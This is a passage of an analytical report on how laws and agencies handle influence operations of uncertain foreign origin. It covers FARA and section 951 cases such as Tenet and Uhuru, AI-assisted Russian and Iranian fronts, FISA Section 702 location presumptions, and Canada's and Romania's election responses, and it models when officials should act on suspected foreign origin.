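"Request" is the hardest word to apply. In a 1982 case about an Irish American group, a federal appeals court placed it somewhere between a command and a plea. The court considered whether the foreign principal had asked particular people to act or had merely appealed to the public. If a Russian official urges all Americans to oppose aid to Ukraine, those who agree do not all become agents, but a blogger whom the official asks to write about it might.

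Section 951 of the federal criminal code (18 U.S.C. 951) covers a narrower set of foreign backers but a broader range of activity. It applies to anyone who agrees to operate in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government or official, without first notifying the Attorney General. The work need not be political or even unlawful in itself. The law does require an agreement, and in 2021 another appeals court held that acting in parallel with a foreign government or sharing its goal is not enough.

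The table compares these laws with the two American rules that depend on payment or government backing.

| Rule | Link that officials must prove | Who must be at the other end | What the proxy must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARA | An order, request, direction or control, plus covered work in the United States | Any foreign principal | For a crime, that the conduct was unlawful |
| Section 951 | An agreement to accept direction or control | A foreign government or official | That the work is for a foreign government, but not that the law requires notice |
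| Foreign spending ban (section 30121) | Money | Any foreign national covered by the ban | That the money was foreign, or facts that should have prompted questions |
| Foreign malign influence (section 3059) | Direction, action on the government's behalf or substantial support | A covered government | Nothing, because the section creates no offence |

In the Tenet case, the founders' position differs from the commentators'. Courthouse News' *Feds target Russian use of US right-wing commentators* reports that the founders allegedly knew where the money came from. They had previously worked for RT, and in messages from that time they called their sponsor "the Russians". Those messages show that they knew RT well, but other evidence is needed to show what they knew about Tenet's funding. Prosecutors did not charge the founders.

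The commentators could arguably have been agents without knowing it, since they made political videos at the request of a company that RT mostly financed. But failing to register under FARA is a crime only if done "willfully", and people who believed the story about the banker would not have met that standard. Several of them, including Tim Pool, said publicly that if the allegations were true, Tenet had deceived them.

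The cover story should have raised a question under FARA, because a banker living in Paris would also be a foreign principal. But FARA exempts some work that does not mainly serve a foreign interest, and commentators who thought they were selling their opinions to a private investor could have relied on that exemption. The false investor therefore hid Russia from the audience and also made the commentators' position look lawful to them.

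### Activists who already agreed with Moscow

Tenet was a new company set up with foreign money, while the Uhuru case concerned a foreign government's representative working with a domestic political movement that already shared some of that government's views.

Omali Yeshitela founded the African People's Socialist Party, part of the Uhuru Movement, decades before it had any contact with Aleksandr Ionov, a Moscow activist whom prosecutors linked to Russian intelligence. In April 2023 a grand jury charged Yeshitela, Penny Hess and Jesse Nevel under section 951 with acting as Russian agents. It also charged the three and Augustus Romain, who led another group, with conspiring to do so.

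Democracy Now!'s *Florida Jury Finds Uhuru 3 Guilty of Conspiracy* (2024) reports that prosecutors argued at trial that the First Amendment did not protect the activities because Ionov had directed them. The defence argued that the government was trying to silence people who had criticised American foreign policy.

The clearest evidence of direction concerns Romain. According to the appeals court's opinion, as published by FindLaw, Ionov told him to protest at Meta, sent him banners to print with slogans such as "Stop Meta Fascism", and booked flights and hotels for him and his associates. Ionov also asked for videos to pass to Russian media. Someone who agreed with all the slogans could still have been acting under another person's direction.

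ABC News' *Black rights activists convicted of conspiracy* reports that on 12 September 2024 the jury convicted all four of conspiracy but acquitted Yeshitela, Hess and Nevel of acting as agents. The judge later sentenced each of the four to three years' probation and 300 hours of community service.

The verdict need not be contradictory, although *US court upholds ‘Foreign Agents Registration’ law conviction* (2026), an article in the socialist weekly The Militant, calls it that. Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime and a step towards it by at least one member, so jurors could have found that the three agreed to act under Ionov's direction without being sure that they then did so. Juries don't give reasons, so the verdict could also have been a compromise. The jury never had to decide whether Romain had acted as an agent, because the grand jury had charged him only with conspiracy.

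In August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, upheld the convictions. According to The Militant, the judges held that the law is "content neutral", meaning that it does not single out speech for its message. Courts still review content-neutral laws under the First Amendment, using a less strict test that asks whether the law serves an important government interest, so the newspaper overstates the point when it concludes that the amendment doesn't apply. The Militant also describes the case as a FARA prosecution, although the charges rested on section 951. The court ruled that the defendants could be guilty under section 951 without knowing of the duty to notify the Attorney General. Not knowing would have been a much stronger defence under FARA's "willfully" standard.

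The ruling lets activists stay within the law simply by notifying the government. But a small radical group may reasonably fear the consequences of telling the Attorney General that it works with Russians, much as the addressees in *Lamont* feared asking for their own mail. The argument for the rule is strongest when there is evidence of specific instructions, as with the protest at Meta, and weaker when the evidence consists of travel, friendly meetings and shared opinions.

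### Staff who did not know their employer

*Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes Russian operators who ran a research organisation in Latin America with local staff. The organisation, called the Social Research Center, presented itself as a platform for studying the Indian diaspora in the region. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, was invented. OpenAI found that the employees apparently did their research "in good faith" and did not know they were working for Russians (quoted in Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

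Several signs pointed to Russian control. The operators wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian, used VPNs because OpenAI does not offer its service in Russia, and had the model help write reports to their superiors. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026), some of these reports discussed wage scales and whom to hire and fire. An outside observer or ordinary employee would be unlikely to handle such decisions, so OpenAI judged that the Russians probably ran the Center themselves.

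OpenAI was less certain about who employed the operators. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to the Wagner Group's influence operations, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. They may have worked for Politology, but a contractor or a rival could have asked the same questions, and OpenAI did not name a responsible group. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators also sometimes took credit for events they had not caused, so their reports need care as evidence.

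Some of their claims proved true. The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. The school, like the Center's researchers, had unknowingly carried out a Russian plan.

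The Center was harder to expose than the International Burke Institute, the fake Israeli think tank. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the Institute's website listed at least three current and former Council experts who had never heard of it. A reader could have discovered this by emailing one of them, but anyone who contacted the Center's researchers would have reached real people who believed their employer was independent.

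The Iranian operation in the same OpenAI report used no local staff. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors, and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. According to NPR, which cites NBC News, the UK-based Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. It later removed their author pages.

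Editors who accept an article on its merits are not ordinarily agents of whoever wrote it, and FARA excludes the genuine journalism of independent American-owned news organisations. These limits rightly protect the press, but they also mean that an Iranian operator may reach American readers through an editor whom the law does not cover. The articles drew few comments or reactions, although one outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers.

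### Real accounts in Africa and Moldova

Russian operators in Africa have hired people who already run social media accounts for a living. Meta described two such networks in December 2025. The larger involved freelancers in eight countries, some of whom advertised their services on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. The freelancers used their own established accounts to create Pages that imitated local news outlets, then ran nearly identical advertisements praising Russia's role in Africa and attacking France and the United States. The advertisements disguised words with spellings such as "fr@nce".

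About 621,400 accounts followed at least one of the 70 Pages, and the network spent about $107,300 on advertising, mostly in dollars, South African rand and Nigerian naira. The campaign was African by the operators' location, their nationality and the apparent place of publication, and foreign only because of who probably directed it.

Meta believes most of the freelancers did not know that Russians were behind the work. It still removed them because they had tried to evade the rules on political advertising and had used fake accounts to return after earlier removals. Their employers could replace them quickly, so the removals hurt the Russians behind the work less than they hurt the freelancers.

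The smaller network depended on one freelancer in Cameroon, who probably worked for RT employees. The freelancer ran two apparently independent French-language news brands that sometimes showed RT staff without identifying them. Meta thought the freelancer might have known who the client was. If the work had taken place in the United States, that knowledge could have determined whether the freelancer had committed a crime under FARA or had only been deceived.

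Moldovan recruits had more reason to suspect who was paying them. Before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025, an undercover BBC reporter joined a network that offered recruits about 3,000 lei ($170) a month to post on TikTok and Facebook against the pro-European governing party. Organisers trained them online and taught them to write posts with ChatGPT. They were to be paid through Promsvyazbank, a Russian state-owned bank, and the BBC linked the network to the fugitive politician Ilan Shor.

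The BBC traced at least 90 TikTok accounts to the network, with more than 23 million views since January. Moldova has only about 2.4 million people, but one person can account for many views, and the total is not evidence that anyone changed a vote. The recruits were Moldovans, so they did not need to invent local identities.

Meta's removals in Moldova that year show that a purely foreign network may achieve little by comparison. One network run from Russia had Pages with about 146 followers and spent around $24 on advertisements. A domestic network had Instagram accounts with about 119,400 followers. It published interviews with residents of Gagauzia, an autonomous region, under the name "Voice of Gagauzia", and covertly promoted a political party. Meta linked it to people associated with the regional government and did not name a foreign principal.

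### Firms that serve clients at home and abroad

Many principals rent a front rather than build one. *Analysing Multidisciplinary Approaches to Fight Large-Scale Digital Influence Operations* (Arroyo, Mata Milla and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which clients pay monthly fees for networks of fake or stolen accounts. Some vendors instead take a share of the client's gains, for example when false news lowers a company's share price. Clients may pay in cryptocurrency. Vendors can also route traffic through household internet connections so that an account appears to be in whichever country the client prefers.

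STOIC, the Israeli firm that Meta and OpenAI exposed in 2024, ran several covert campaigns around the world, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024). Besides comments supporting Israel over Gaza, it produced posts that criticised India's governing party and praised the opposition, according to GZERO Media's *Generative influence*. The firm's nationality does not show who wanted the Indian posts, because an Indian politician can hire an Israeli company as easily as a foreign government can.

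Some vendors also reuse accounts between campaigns. In 2023 an international group of reporters posed as clients of Tal Hanan, an Israeli who sold access to software that controlled more than 30,000 fake profiles. The reporters traced the software's profiles to campaigns in about 20 countries, and most of the campaigns were about commercial disputes.

This kind of reuse makes it a mistake to classify an account as foreign or domestic. Suppose a firm runs twelve campaigns in one country, eleven for local businesses and candidates and one for a foreign government. An agency that proved the foreign contract existed, then picked a campaign at random, would have a one-in-twelve chance of picking the foreign one. To do better, it would need the firm's client list or payment records, which would also show what the eleven domestic clients had been doing.

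The Iranian journalists may be another case. OpenAI thought the activity resembled a commercial firm's campaign for hire, but could not identify the firm or its client. If it was a hired campaign, the client may not have been Iran's government, and without evidence of a state client the operation might not meet the British foreign power condition.

### The 2025 limit on prosecutions

In a memorandum of 5 February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi closed the FBI's task force and limited criminal charges under FARA and section 951 to conduct resembling traditional espionage. She told the Justice Department's FARA staff to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance.

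A reasonable argument for restraint is that FARA defines an agent so broadly that it could cover charities and campaigners who cooperate openly with foreign partners, and that a prosecutor who can choose among many technical violations can single out political opponents. The memorandum came too late to prevent the trial of the Uhuru defendants, who would probably share these concerns.

The restriction weakens enforcement most in cases where an American knowingly helps a foreign government hide its role. The Treasury can sanction RT and its employees but, under the order on election interference, cannot sanction an American who takes their money. Criminal charges were the main threat against such a person. The Tenet operation used shell companies and false names, as spies do, but its purpose was to publish videos rather than steal secrets, so a prosecutor following the memorandum might well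 decline to bring a similar case.

Civil enforcement is a poor substitute for prosecution. The Attorney General can ask a court to order someone to register without proving that the person broke the law willfully. But in a 2024 case against the casino developer Steve Wynn, a federal appeals court in Washington held that the government cannot compel registration once the relationship with the foreign principal has ended. Covert campaigns usually end when someone exposes them, so it is often too late to compel registration by the time the government learns of one.

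The memorandum restricts charges but not investigations. The Militant reports that a separate presidential memorandum of September 2025, on domestic political violence, called for greater use of FARA. According to the newspaper, three left-wing organisations, including The People's Forum, received federal subpoenas in July 2026 for their financial records and contributors' names. An organisation that receives such a subpoena may have to reveal its donors even if prosecutors never charge anyone.

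## What happens when no origin can be established

OpenAI had good evidence of deception in the case of the invented Iranian journalists, but it could not identify the firm or the client behind them. A body whose powers depend on origin needs a default rule for what it must assume or do when origin is unknown. As AI weakens the evidence of origin, such bodies will have to rely on these rules in more cases.

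When officials can't establish where content came from, they may treat it as foreign, do nothing, act on a suspicion about its origin, or apply a rule that ignores origin.

### Treating the unknown as foreign

The clearest American example is Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008. It lets intelligence agencies compel American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of non-US persons abroad without a separate court order for each target. *Adapting U.S. Electronic Surveillance Laws, Policies, and Practices* (Manpearl, 2020) reports more than 164,000 targets in 2018. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives ODNI's estimate for 2025 as 349,823.

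The steps for choosing a target appear, with many passages blacked out, in the NSA's *Procedures Used by the National Security Agency for Targeting Non-United States Persons* (2023):

1. An analyst examines the lead that drew attention to the person, what the agencies already know about the person's location, and the results of further location checks. From all the circumstances, the analyst must reasonably believe that the person is abroad.
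2. The analyst considers whether the person is a US person. Without specific information, the analyst presumes that someone who is believed to be abroad, or whose location is unknown, is not.
3. The analyst explains in writing why the person is likely to have foreign intelligence of an approved kind.
4. The analyst cites the evidence about location, and a reviewer confirms that the citations are there before collection starts.
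5. Analysts keep checking. If the target turns out to be in the United States or to be a US person, the NSA must stop collecting without delay.

The presumption applies only to the second step. The first step still requires a reasonable belief that the person is abroad, so an analyst who has no idea where someone is cannot rely on the presumption to spy on them.

The presumption matters more for people the agency never chose as targets. The agency collects emails sent to a target along with the target's own messages, and the sender may be anyone. The NSA's *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency*, dated July 2024, governs such material. It applies the same presumption to people whose location is unknown. Under it, analysts treat people known to be in the United States as US persons unless there is reason to think otherwise. When a report mentions a US person, the agency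 must usually replace the name with a generic term. The agency can keep and share foreign communications about anyone else in any form that other law permits.

For people known to be abroad, this default will usually be right, because very few of them are Americans. It is less reliable for people whose location is unknown, since many Americans hide theirs. Six members of Congress raised the problem in a March 2026 letter to the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Senator Wyden, 2026). Millions of Americans use VPNs, often on the advice of agencies including the FBI and the NSA itself. Hundreds or thousands of customers from many countries may share one VPN server, so their traffic all appears to come from one address.

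Companies sell lists of VPN addresses, so an observer can often tell that someone is using a VPN without learning where that person is. An American who uses one may therefore be treated as a person of unknown location, and so presumed foreign. If an analyst took a foreign VPN server's address to be the user's location, the American might also meet the requirement of being abroad. The lawmakers asked the director to tell the public whether this happens, but did not say that it does. Outsiders can't work it out because the published procedures conceal most of the location checks.

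The letter also cites Executive Order 12333, under which agencies collect some foreign communications in bulk. Defense Department procedures under that order presume that anyone "whose location is not known to be in the United States" is not a US person. Bulk collection has no individual target whose location an analyst must first assess, so there are fewer checks on the presumption.

The reverse presumption can help a foreign operator. The Iranians Meta removed in August 2026 connected only through American and Canadian servers, so an analyst who trusted the servers' addresses would have treated them as Americans. The same analyst would have treated an American on a Romanian server as a foreigner.

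### Safeguards and the missing law

Section 702 forbids "reverse targeting", in which an agency picks a foreigner abroad in order to read the messages of someone in the United States. The Justice Department reviews every targeting decision after collection starts, according to the official summary *Targeting Under FISA Section 702*. The department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also inspect the NSA's work about every two months, and the NSA must report within five business days any incident in which it mistakenly targeted an American.

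The NSA must ordinarily destroy a purely domestic message once it recognises what it has collected. The director can make written exceptions, one message at a time, if the agency had properly targeted the sender or recipient. The message must also contain significant foreign intelligence, evidence of a crime, information about a security weakness in government systems, or a warning of serious harm to life or property. An honest mistake about someone's location can therefore leave the government with evidence against that person.

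The NSA procedures contain a small example of the opposite default, in which uncertainty restricts the agency. If its location checks break down, the agency may not use what it collected during the breakdown until it concludes that the target was probably abroad.

Some scholars would make that the general rule. Manpearl discusses a proposal to presume that the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, covers a communication unless the government can establish that no US person took part. The government would find that very hard to establish when people hide their locations. He prefers a new legal category for foreigners who appear to be inside the United States. A court could approve surveillance of them on reasonable suspicion that they have foreign intelligence, a lower standard than the probable cause FISA normally requires. This would help an agency facing the Iranians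 on American servers, but it would not help the American on a foreign server.

Section 702, the law behind all this, is currently expired. Congress failed to renew it before the end of 12 June 2026, after a long dispute over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected material for Americans' communications. According to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), a compromise seemed possible until President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting Director of National Intelligence, and Democrats withdrew their support.

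Collection has continued because the repeal left existing court orders in force until they expire. The surveillance court issued its latest order on 17 March 2026, according to a letter from senators that Wyden's office reproduced in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026). The agencies can therefore continue collecting until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Companies that refuse to cooperate in the meantime risk fines of $250,000 a day.

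After that date, the government would generally need a court order for each target, based on FISA's ordinary standard of probable cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). It could then no longer target someone of unknown allegiance, at least for this kind of collection. The presumption in Executive Order 12333 would remain, because the order does not depend on Section 702.

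Supporters of the program want to restore it before the new Congress meets. Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, the Democrat who had told reporters about Russia's midterm campaign in October, also wants a vote before January because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". A coalition of advocacy groups wrote a letter against the plan (Demand Progress, 2026, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*). By 18 November negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include the program.

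The FBI reported 7,413 searches for Americans' communications in 2025, up from 5,518 in 2024 but far below the 119,383 in 2022. A warrant requirement would cover such searches, but it would do little for Americans whom the agencies had not recognised as American, so the presumption would still affect who benefits.

This presumption applies to surveillance, and nothing in the Section 702 procedures lets an official call a post foreign propaganda because nobody can find its author. Using the presumption that way would be a mistake, because an agency can destroy an email it should not have collected, but a public accusation stays public. The NSA also starts with people it has some reason to think are abroad and worth watching, while an anonymous post about an election could have come from anyone.

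### Doing nothing

Canada in 2021 is an example of the opposite default. Kenny Chiu, a Conservative MP from Richmond, British Columbia, had proposed a public registry of people who lobby for foreign governments. During that year's election campaign, WeChat posts and articles on Chinese-language sites misrepresented the bill as a threat to Chinese Canadians. Chiu was an immigrant from Hong Kong, and many of the people reading these claims were his constituents.

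Rapid Response Mechanism Canada, the foreign ministry's monitoring team, saw the material during the campaign. Its analysts suspected Chinese involvement but could not establish that Beijing had directed or coordinated the posts. Some Chinese-language outlets in Canada may repeat Beijing's positions because their owners agree with them or want to avoid trouble, and some residents sincerely objected to a registry. Much of the discussion also took place in private chat groups that the analysts couldn't read.

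Canada had a panel of five senior civil servants who could warn the public during a campaign. They made no announcement, and Chiu lost his seat. He later told Justice Hogue's inquiry that it was like drowning while officials watched. In her first report, in May 2024, Hogue found a reasonable possibility that the false stories had affected the result in his district, but could not be certain. She also found that foreign interference had not changed which party won the election.

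Doubt about origin was only part of the reason the panel said nothing. It could speak only if it judged that events threatened Canada's ability to hold a free and fair election, and a campaign against one candidate might not have met that threshold even with proof that China directed it. Officials did not know whether the campaign against Chiu was a foreign operation or an ugly domestic argument, and they did not intervene.

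There is a good case for that choice. If officials had wrongly attributed the posts to Beijing, the government would have told Chinese Canadians in the middle of an election that their own opposition to a bill was Beijing's work. Many of them already worried that a registry would cast suspicion on them. Officials could have corrected only the posts' claims about the bill, without determining where the posts came from. But it was a Conservative bill under a Liberal government, and civil servants who explained it to voters would have been taking part in the campaign, whichever side they helped.

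In 2025 the government spoke publicly three times about operations linked to China:

- In February it reported a coordinated campaign on WeChat against Chrystia Freeland, who was running for the Liberal leadership.
- On 7 April, three weeks before the general election, it reported posts about Prime Minister Mark Carney from Youli-Youmian, a popular WeChat news account. Intelligence reporting had linked the account to a Communist Party commission that oversees law enforcement. Some of the posts praised Carney and others attacked him.
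- On 21 April it described an effort to discredit Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate and critic of Beijing for whom the Hong Kong police had offered a reward, and to suppress information about him in Chinese-language searches.

Officials had become more willing to speak, and they told the public about the posts on Carney even though they did not think the posts had endangered the election. They also had better evidence in the Carney case, where they could name an account with a known sponsor. Without such a link, they would have had little to announce about Chiu even under the more open practice of 2025.

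An operator can make its origin harder to establish by abandoning accounts that investigators know. France's Viginum needs far longer to link an operation to a new group than to a familiar one. A Canadian campaign lasts between 37 and 51 days, so if an operation began during one, an attribution that took two months would come after the vote.

### Acting anyway

Romania annulled its 2024 presidential election while the origin of a campaign supporting one candidate was still in doubt. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom polls had placed well behind the leaders, won the first round on 24 November with about 23 percent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending, and videos promoting him had spread widely on TikTok.

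The Constitutional Court initially confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence documents about the campaign. They described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that became highly active about two weeks before the vote, and a TikTok user who had paid influencers $381,000 in a month. One document compared an influencer campaign with a slogan about balance and integrity to one Russia had run in Ukraine before the 2022 invasion. The documents suggested that a state was involved but did not prove that Russia had directed the effort.

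On 6 December the court annulled the whole election, after Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the second round. The judges based the decision on undeclared campaign funding, the misuse of digital technology and AI, and the unequal treatment of candidates on social media, not on a finding that Russia was responsible. But the court had reversed itself within four days, after the release of documents that pointed towards a foreign state, and politicians at home and abroad defended the annulment as a response to Russian interference.

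The account of the campaign changed two weeks later, when the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced money for the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition with its own presidential candidate. The party had hired a communications firm, which used a platform that connects advertisers with influencers. The influencers read scripts describing the qualities of a good president without naming anyone, and the comments below filled with Georgescu's name. The firm said that somebody had altered its original campaign slogan. The party denied intending to help Georgescu.

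A domestic actor had thus paid for part of the campaign that intelligence officials had compared to a Russian operation. Foreign involvement is still possible, since someone could have hijacked the campaign by flooding the comments, and a Russian operator would have had a motive. But the campaign's resemblance to a known Russian method turned out to be poor evidence of who had paid for it.

In January 2025 the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe, published an urgent report on when courts may cancel elections. It did not rule on the Romanian decision itself. Its standard was demanding in several respects:

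- A court should cancel an election only in exceptional circumstances, under clear rules, when irregularities may have affected the outcome.
- The decision should identify the violations and the evidence for them precisely.
- Classified intelligence can provide context but should not be the sole basis, because voters and candidates can't check it.
- The people affected should be able to put their case.

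The Commission recognised that breaches committed through online campaigning are hard to prove, but did not require less proof for that reason. Its standard applies equally to foreign and domestic misconduct. If Romanian investigators had shown with public evidence that hidden money affected the result, the judges would not have needed to know whether the money came from Moscow or from a party office in Bucharest.

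Later evidence is mixed. In September 2025 Romanian prosecutors charged Georgescu with offences against the constitutional order and described online campaigns by companies linked to Russia. He denies wrongdoing. In February 2026 Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published a report quoting TikTok's statement to the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts tied to his campaign. The committee's majority strongly criticises European platform regulation, but the statement is TikTok's own and concerns one of the documents' most widely quoted claims. TikTok also had an interest in playing down a failure on its service.

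Election officials barred Georgescu from the new election, which Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won in May 2025. If the annulment stopped a foreign government from choosing a president, it was very valuable. If most of the manipulation was domestic, the court could still have had good grounds, but the public case for them was not ready when it acted. The court cancelled millions of people's votes on evidence that they could not examine, and some of that evidence soon looked different.

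### Ignoring origin

A rule that does not mention origin needs no default for cases where the origin is unknown. Meta could therefore remove the network aimed at Moldova and Madagascar without knowing who ran it.

Such a rule avoids the errors of the other three. It doesn't treat an American on a VPN as a foreigner, make a candidate wait for an attribution that never comes, or let a court cancel a vote because of a resemblance. But it leaves the origin unknown, and for some purposes the origin matters. Voters may reasonably want to know that a foreign government is trying to mislead them, and the Treasury cannot sanction an unknown operator. The rule also applies to citizens. Meta may remove an American activist who runs ten false profiles, but an intelligence agency applying the same rule could investigate her, which the laws that followed the Church Committee were meant to prevent.

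### How sure an official should be

Unless a rule ignores origin, someone has to decide when the evidence of foreign origin is good enough. An official might act against an operation that turns out to be domestic, causing harm A, which includes damage to citizens' speech and to trust in the agency. Or the official might fail to act against one that turns out to be foreign, causing harm B.

Let p be the probability that the operation is foreign. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × A, since acting is a mistake only if the operation is domestic. The expected cost of holding back is p × B. Acting is the better choice when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × A, which rearranges to:

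p > A / (A + B)

The threshold for acting depends only on the ratio between two harms: wrongly acting against citizens and failing to act against a foreign source. If the harms are equal, the official should act whenever foreign origin is more likely than not. If wrongly acting against citizens is four times worse, the official should act only when the probability of foreign origin is above 80 percent. If it is 99 times worse, the threshold is 99 percent.

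Suppose fake accounts posted the video of burning ballots, and an official at an agency with a foreign-only mandate considers A four times as large as B. The probabilities below come from the earlier worked example, in which AI removes most of the value of odd phrasing as evidence and a technical link restores some certainty. Costs are in units of B.

| Evidence about the accounts | Probability of foreign origin | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of holding back | Better choice |
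|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd phrasing, before AI | 75% | 1.00 | 0.75 | Hold back |
| Odd phrasing, after AI | 37.5% | 2.50 | 0.38 | Hold back |
| Odd phrasing after AI, plus a technical link | 86% | 0.56 | 0.86 | Act |

The first case is close. An official who thought wrongly treating citizens as foreign agents was only twice as bad as missing a foreign operation would have a threshold of 67 percent. Before AI made odd phrasing less informative, that official would have acted on it alone. Now the same official would hold back, even with the same video and the same values. To act at 37.5 percent, an official would have to think missing a foreign operation was at least 1.7 times as bad as wrongly treating citizens as foreign agents.

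If the evidence of origin falls below the threshold for establishing it, the default determines what happens. With an 80 percent threshold, the four defaults would treat the ballot video as follows.

| Default | 75% | 37.5% | 86% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the unknown as foreign | Treat as foreign | Treat as foreign, unless there is a reasonable belief that the operators are domestic | Treat as foreign |
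| Do nothing | Stay silent | Stay silent | Origin established, so the agency may act |
| Act anyway | Act because of the danger to the vote | Act because of the danger to the vote | Act, with better evidence |
| Ignore origin | Remove the fake accounts; say the video is fake | The same | The same |

The defaults differ most in the middle column, where the operation is probably domestic and treating unknown origin as foreign would be wrong about five times in eight. A presumption modelled on Section 702 might no longer apply there, depending on whether officials accepted a 62.5 percent chance as a reasonable belief about these particular people. That figure comes mainly from how common domestic networks are, and an agency might insist on evidence about the accounts themselves.

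If the agency instead does nothing when an operation has a 75 percent chance of being foreign, it will on average miss three foreign operations for every domestic one it spares. Whether this is acceptable depends on the agency's powers. A country might well accept it if the agency can open investigations into citizens, but doing nothing is harder to defend if the agency can only publish a notice.

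The harm from a mistake depends on the action, so a single agency should have several thresholds. It can say that the video is fake without any view about its origin. Calling the video "probably foreign" does less damage if wrong than naming a government. Cancelling an election by mistake does so much harm that, if foreign origin were the only justification, even the 86 percent in the strongest case would fall well short. Reading a foreign suspect's email can be partly reversed, which helps explain why the NSA may start on a reasonable belief.

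The formula leaves out the option of waiting. Two months before a vote, an official who is 75 percent sure an operation is foreign can look for a technical link, and might either pass the threshold or find that the operation is domestic. Two days before the vote, the official has no time to look, and missing a foreign operation would do the most harm. In 2018, Facebook chose not to wait and removed 32 accounts without learning who ran them.

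Nobody can measure A and B precisely, and people tend to choose values that suit them. A government that expects to gain from a foreign operation will find reasons to rate B low, and one that wants to discredit its critics will rate A low. Writing the ratio down before an election, when officials don't yet know whom the next operation will favour, would make this harder.

Foreign operators can also respond to the threshold by hiding their technical traces. If they do this well enough to bring the 86 percent below 80, the official holds back and they get whatever treatment the default provides, while careless operators are still exposed.

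## Claims of foreign interference as a ground for power at home

The formula for when to act on suspected foreign origin, p > A / (A + B), counts only the harm of wrongly acting against citizens (A) and the harm of missing a foreign operation (B). But officials may also gain something by acting, such as a power they would otherwise lack or an advantage over a rival. If that gain is worth G, the threshold falls to:

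p > (A − G) / (A + B)

If A is four times B, a gain worth twice B lowers the required probability from 80 to 40 percent. A gain worth four times B lowers it to zero, so the official has a reason to allege foreign interference without any evidence.

Legislators wrote origin tests to restrain officials, but a rule that lets officials act only when something is foreign also gives them a reason to call it foreign. Republicans and Democrats accuse each other of exploiting this. President Trump made that charge against the offices he closed in 2025, and in 2026 his opponents accused his administration of using claims of foreign interference as a pretext for taking control of elections.

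### The Fulton County search

On 28 January 2026, FBI agents with a search warrant took more than 600 boxes of 2020 election records from Fulton County, the most populous county in Georgia. Trump lost the state by 11,779 votes in 2020 and has long blamed fraud in Fulton. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, watched part of the search.

The investigation itself was about local record-keeping. It began on 5 January with a referral from Kurt Olsen, whom Trump had appointed Director of Election Security and Integrity, according to Judge J.P. Boulee's ruling in *Pitts v. United States* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia. In the affidavit for the warrant, an agent from the FBI's Public Corruption and Civil Rights Squad described missing ballot images, possible duplicate ballots, unsigned printouts from counting machines, suspiciously "pristine"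 ballots and problems with a hand-count audit. One witness thought someone might have added the duplicates on purpose, but also said they had not changed the result and had favoured Trump.

The warrant cited two criminal laws, as Bower, Columbus and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Have Questions About the FBI's Fulton County Search*. One requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, and the other forbids fraud and coercion in registration and voting. Neither crime depends on foreign involvement, so the FBI did not need a foreign link to investigate.

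Gabbard needed a claim of foreign interference to explain her presence at the FBI search. On 2 February she wrote to the Democrats Jim Himes and Mark Warner that the president had asked her to attend. She cited her "broad statutory authority" over intelligence on election security, including "foreign and other malign influence" (letter reproduced in Townhall, 2026, *Republicans Have an Ineptitude Problem*). She acknowledged arranging a call in which Trump thanked the agents, but wrote that neither she nor Trump had given instructions (Tucker, 2026, *Gabbard says Trump requested her presence at FBI search*).

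Himes and Warner had objected the day after the search. In a letter published by House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026), they asked what legal authority she had relied on and reminded her of her testimony that turning intelligence powers inward can devastate Americans' privacy and civil liberties. They also pointed out that she had dismantled the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Warner later argued that her office may take part in such a case only if there is foreign involvement, according to Lokmat Times.

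Bower, Columbus and colleagues, who include a former FBI agent and a former federal prosecutor, also objected on practical grounds that Gabbard had made herself a possible witness in any trial by attending. They added that defence lawyers could argue that her office belonged to the prosecution team and had to search its files for evidence that might help their clients.

At a Senate hearing on 18 March, Gabbard said that she had gone only to observe, that she had not taken part in law enforcement because "that does not exist within my authorities", and that she did not know what was in the warrant (Mitchell, 2026, *Tulsi Gabbard Addresses Fulton County FBI Probe*). If so, she did not run the search, but she had invoked her authority over intelligence without reading the factual basis for the case, and so could not have known whether it involved anything foreign.

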